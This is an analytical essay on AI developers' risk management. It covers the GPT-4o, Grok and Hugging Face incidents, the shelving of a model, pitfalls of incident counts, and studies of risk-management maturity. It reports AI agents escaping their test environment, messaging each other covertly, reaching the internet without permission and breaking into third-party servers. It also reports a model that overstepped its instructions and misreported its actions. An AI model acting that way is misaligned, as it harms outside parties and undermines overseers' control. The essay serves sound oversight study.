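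In terms of the risk management cycle, OpenAI had identified the risk but had not measured it, and it gave a vague warning too little weight in its decision. Hindsight may make the mistake look more obvious than it was. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. If that happens every month, overruling them was routine. OpenAI also noticed the problem and reversed the update within days, which requires a working process for monitoring and response.

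xAI's failure in July 2025 was cruder. Its chatbot Grok, which replies to people on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. In a statement quoted by The Post Millennial, xAI traced this to a software update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, which unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions. One of them, according to a TechCrunch article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, described Grok as unafraid to offend "people who are politically correct". In xAI's account, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the old code also made Grok susceptible to extremist views in users' posts.

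xAI failed at change control, the practice of reviewing and testing every change before it reaches the public. It identified the faulty change but did not explain why no test had caught it. The public seems to have done much of the detection. xAI's first response, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), credited X's millions of users with helping it find and fix problems quickly.

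xAI had also had a warning. In May 2025 Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions and promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring. Less than two months later, another bad change got through. A repeated failure is better evidence of immaturity than a single one, because a mature organisation is supposed to change its methods after the first.

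After the July posts, xAI removed the old code and said it had restructured the system, but this may not have addressed the whole cause. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had updated Grok's public instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. If those instructions contributed, better change control would not have been enough, because xAI had written them on purpose.

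In the most serious of these cases, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

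Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had two early warnings. Around the end of May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another through a shared tool and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring system flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to the same kind of messages. The staff on call decided the test did not need to stop.

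The agents then ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords for other software. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles by unintended means.

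The monitoring worked in this case, but the response failed. A rule fixed in advance, such as stopping any test in which an agent reaches the internet without permission, would have left less to the judgement of whoever was on call. OpenAI also misread the incident at first. Its account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, describes how it initially saw a security problem and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The difference affects what needs to be fixed, because closing a security hole does not correct behaviour that the model learned in training.

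OpenAI has tightened the isolation of its research systems. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI hopes these documents will grow into safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about a system's risk, but accepts that they may not become as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

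The companies wrote all these explanations under public pressure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's technical report contains none of its employees' reasoning. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether the staff on call lacked information, training or the authority to stop the test, each of which would need a different remedy. The cases are also all failures. Other developers may regularly skip the same checks without anything going wrong, so three post-mortems can show how a weak process leads to harm, but they can't show how often it does.

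### The release that OpenAI stopped

In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI scrapped the planned October launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns that researchers had raised during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Jain gave two reasons for shelving the model: it was too deceptive, and it would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within authorised limits and one on reporting its own actions. These faults would be especially worrying together, because a model that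 oversteps its instructions and misreports what it did is hard to correct.

Outsiders can infer that OpenAI tested for these faults before release and that someone had the authority to act on the results. OpenAI also had a lot to lose from the decision, because it had already promoted the model as state of the art in software engineering and several other fields. This looks like progress compared with the GPT-4o launch, when OpenAI gave good figures more weight than the testers' doubts. It is also consistent with OpenAI's promise in 2025 to treat deception as a reason to block a launch.

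OpenAI's decision to shelve the model does not show outsiders how good its process is in general. Its public explanation gave no score that the model had to reach, so outsiders cannot check whether the company set a threshold before it saw the results. They also cannot tell how many other models passed that should have failed. OpenAI shelved the model two months after the Hugging Face incident, while state attorneys general were asking questions, and it might have been less strict under less pressure. The decision is evidence that the final check worked, but also that something had gone wrong earlier, in training.

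OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. Other developers may have stopped releases without the public finding out, so a lack of news reports about a company stopping a release is poor evidence that it never does.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, sets out a series of protections: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff begin to use a model, and further safeguards at public release. The shelving is one piece of evidence that OpenAI uses these protections in practice. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but objects that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. A better internal process would not answer that objection, because the company could still decide to release such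 a product next time.

### Why incident counts mislead

Comparing developers by incident counts can mislead, even if it avoids picking out cases, because developers that look harder find more. Suppose one firm's systems have 10 faults and the firm detects 80% of them, while another firm's have 20 faults and it detects 20%. If both report everything they find, the first reports 8 faults and the second reports 4, so the more mature firm appears twice as bad although its systems have half as many faults.

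In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson compared medication errors across hospital units. She found higher detected error rates in units whose nurses rated their managers and working relationships more highly, and concluded that nurses in those units were probably more willing to report errors. The study covered only a few units, but it illustrates why judging teams by their incident counts can penalise those that report openly.

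An outside test can help to distinguish how many faults a system has from how many the firm detects. Suppose independent testers examine both firms' systems, find half of the faults in each, and compare their lists with the firms' own.

| | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Faults the firm found | 8 | 4 |
| Faults the outside testers found | 5 | 10 |
| Faults on both lists | 4 | 2 |
| Estimated total | 8 × 5 ÷ 4 = 10 | 4 × 10 ÷ 2 = 20 |

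The first firm had already found four of the testers' five faults, which suggests that it detects about 80% of all faults. It found eight itself, so the estimated total is ten (eight divided by 0.8). Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The method assumes that the two searches are independent, but for AI they often aren't, because a subtle fault is likely to escape both. The lists then overlap too much and the estimate is too low. Even so, a low overlap would be a strong warning about a firm's own testing.

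Public databases add more distortions. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes how likely people are to report an incident, how widely a system is used, and how often it does harm per use. In simple terms,

reported incidents = use × harm per use × share reported.

The number of harms reported in the press can more than quadruple even as a chatbot becomes 40% safer for each user. For example, a chatbot might grow from 1 million to 3 million users in a year, while harm falls from 10 cases per million users to 6 and the share of cases that reaches the press rises from 20% to 50%. The number of cases would then rise from 10 to 18, and the number reported from 2 to 9.

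Mengesha and colleagues tried their approach on conversations in which chatbots encourage, or fail to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among users in the United States. They found two matching reports from 2024 in the AI Incident Database, with an estimated two cases, and 12 reports from 2025, with an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases.

Nearly all of the estimated cases behind this apparent surge in harm must come from three of the 12 reports, which were composite accounts, because six of the others concerned individuals and three described safety tests. One of the composite accounts drew on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. A company that measures a problem and publishes the result can therefore add thousands of cases to the total that would not have been counted if it had never looked.

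To reduce this problem, Mengesha and colleagues estimate harm and use separately and compare the trends. They classify a risk as "mitigating" if both are rising but harm is rising more slowly, and as "escalating" if harm is rising faster. They do not classify a risk when the plausible range for an estimate spans more than a factor of 100. Under-reporting affects trends less than totals, as long as the level of under-reporting stays about the same from year to year. New reporting laws could change that level. These laws may not help outsiders much, because those in California and New York cover only the gravest incidents at a few frontier developers and do not require anyone to publish the reports.

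### Maturity scores and later results

Researchers in other fields have tried to link maturity scores to results statistically. The best-known attempt, *The Valuation Implications of Enterprise Risk Management Maturity* (2015) by Mark Farrell and Ronan Gallagher, used scores from 2006 to 2011 based on the five-level maturity model of RIMS, a professional society for risk managers. Firms with mature risk management had a Tobin's Q (market value divided by the approximate cost of replacing the firm's assets) about 25% higher than less mature firms. If two firms each own $1 billion in assets and investors value the less mature one at $1.5 billion, a 25% premium would value the other at almost $1.9 billion.

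Senior executives' involvement, and its effect on the culture below them, accounted for most of the link between maturity and valuation. This fits many AI engineers' complaint that they see risks but lack support from above. But success could lead to maturity instead, since a successful firm can more easily afford a risk department. Capable managers could also produce both a high valuation and a good maturity score. The firms had chosen to take the assessment, and both RIMS and the software company that developed the model with it have an interest in showing that risk management pays.

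Other studies found less benefit from mature risk management. *Does Enterprise Risk Management Increase Firm Value?* (McShane, Nair and Rustambekov, 2011) used Standard & Poor's ratings of insurers rather than the firms' own answers. Firm value rose with the quality of traditional risk management, but insurers with higher grades for enterprise risk management showed no further increase. The benefit may come mostly from doing traditional risk management well.

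Firm value is also the wrong measure of safety. A developer could become more valuable by releasing a dangerous model early, if other people bear the harm. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) studied bank losses, an outcome closer to safety, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*. They scored American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk functions, including whether the chief risk officer was among the best-paid executives. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and smaller extreme losses on their shares.

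Of the three studies, this one gives the strongest evidence about what low maturity leads to, because the score came before the crisis and measured the power of risk managers more than the volume of their paperwork. Cautious owners could still have chosen both a powerful risk officer and safer loans. Banks could also learn from a long record of loans and losses, while frontier developers have no comparable record for the most severe risks.

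For AI itself, the evidence comes mainly from firms that sell advice. BCG reported in 2023 that companies that prioritised expanding their responsible AI programmes over expanding their AI capabilities had nearly 30% fewer AI failures. The same respondents reported both their company's priorities and its failures. Managers who are proud of their programme may remember fewer failures, which would exaggerate the benefit. But companies with good programmes should notice more failures, which would hide part of the benefit, and it is impossible to tell from a survey which error is larger.

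The consulting firm EY surveyed 975 executives in 2025, and 99% said their organisations had lost money because of AI-related risks. Companies that monitored their AI in real time were more likely to report better revenue growth and cost savings. But almost every company reported a loss, so there was practically no loss-free group to compare the rest with. The link between monitoring and better results may also exist because prosperous companies can afford more monitoring.

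No published study seems to have compared independent maturity ratings of AI developers with independently collected incidents. The AI Safety Index would be a poor basis for one because its grades reflect major safety incidents, so part of any correlation would come from how the grades are assigned. It also covers only nine companies, so a correlation would have to exceed about .67 to be statistically significant, and one unusual company could create or remove the correlation.

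### Costs other than accidents

Weak risk management can also do harm without causing an accident, for instance by giving people false assurance. At OpenAI in 2025, good test results made the GPT-4o update look safe in an area the tests did not cover. A company's public promises can give customers and regulators the same false assurance. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation, and concluded that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to practice. A customer who trusts such a promise may skip their own checks and end up less safe than if the developer had promised nothing.

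Problems discovered late are more disruptive to fix. If OpenAI had stopped its hacking test on 27 June, it would have lost some research time. By August it had paused its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run and was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI also had to investigate its training, which had sometimes rewarded the behaviour behind the incident. Some of this disruption was unavoidable, because stopping one test in June would not have corrected what the models had already learned. But the company would have found the problem sooner, and the incident might not have affected Hugging Face.

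Legal exposure is harder to estimate. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and Sabin reports that attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve internal documents. OpenAI and Google also face a growing number of wrongful-death suits alleging that their chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm. A lawsuit is not evidence of poor risk management until a court has examined what the company knew and did.

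Good records can weaken a company's legal position as well as strengthen it. If staff log an alert and decide not to act on it, a plaintiff can use the log as evidence against the company, which would have no such log if it had never monitored its models. This could discourage developers from looking for problems or recording what they find. Courts and regulators can reduce this incentive by treating a failure to monitor as a fault in itself.

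### The case against formal process

Critics of formal risk management argue that it slows useful work and turns into paperwork. OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. If a delayed model would have been harmless, its users get its benefits later and gain nothing from the delay.

*Accelerate* (2018), by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, provides broader evidence from surveys of thousands of software professionals. Teams that needed approval from an outside manager or board delivered changes more slowly and took longer to recover from failures, but their changes failed just as often. The book concludes that such approval is worse than having no approval process, and recommends lightweight checks instead, such as review by a colleague and automated tests. The answers were self-reports, and companies with fragile software may be the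 ones that impose approval boards, so the boards did not necessarily cause the delays. The finding still counts against the assumption that additional approval makes releases safer.

Surgical checklists show how a useful check can become paperwork. Haynes and colleagues (2009) found that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after eight hospitals around the world introduced a 19-item checklist. Ontario then made hospitals adopt surgical checklists. Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals there and found that deaths went from 0.71% before adoption to 0.65% after, a change small enough to be due to chance, although the hospitals reported very high compliance. One likely reason is that Ontario's death rate was already low, which left less room for improvement. Another is that staff in some hospitals ticked the boxes without changing how they worked. AI developers have done much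 the same when they filled in templates after a project had finished.

The GPT-4o case also partly supports the critics. The informal impressions of experienced testers were right when the formal measurements were wrong, and more tests of the same kind would have added to the false confidence. Only after the failure did OpenAI promise, as part of its remedy, to let testers' judgement block a launch, which should take very little paperwork.

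The argument is weakest where a mistake is hard to reverse. Many of the software teams in *Accelerate* could undo a bad change within hours, so it made sense to release quickly and repair what broke. OpenAI could undo a bad change to GPT-4o because the model ran on its own servers and the older version was still available. It could not recall the private code that its agents had downloaded from Hugging Face in time to prevent the breach, and a developer that publishes a model's files cannot retrieve every copy. A research group could reasonably keep its checks light for an experiment it can delete, and require a full assessment before it gives an agent internet access or releases a model's files.
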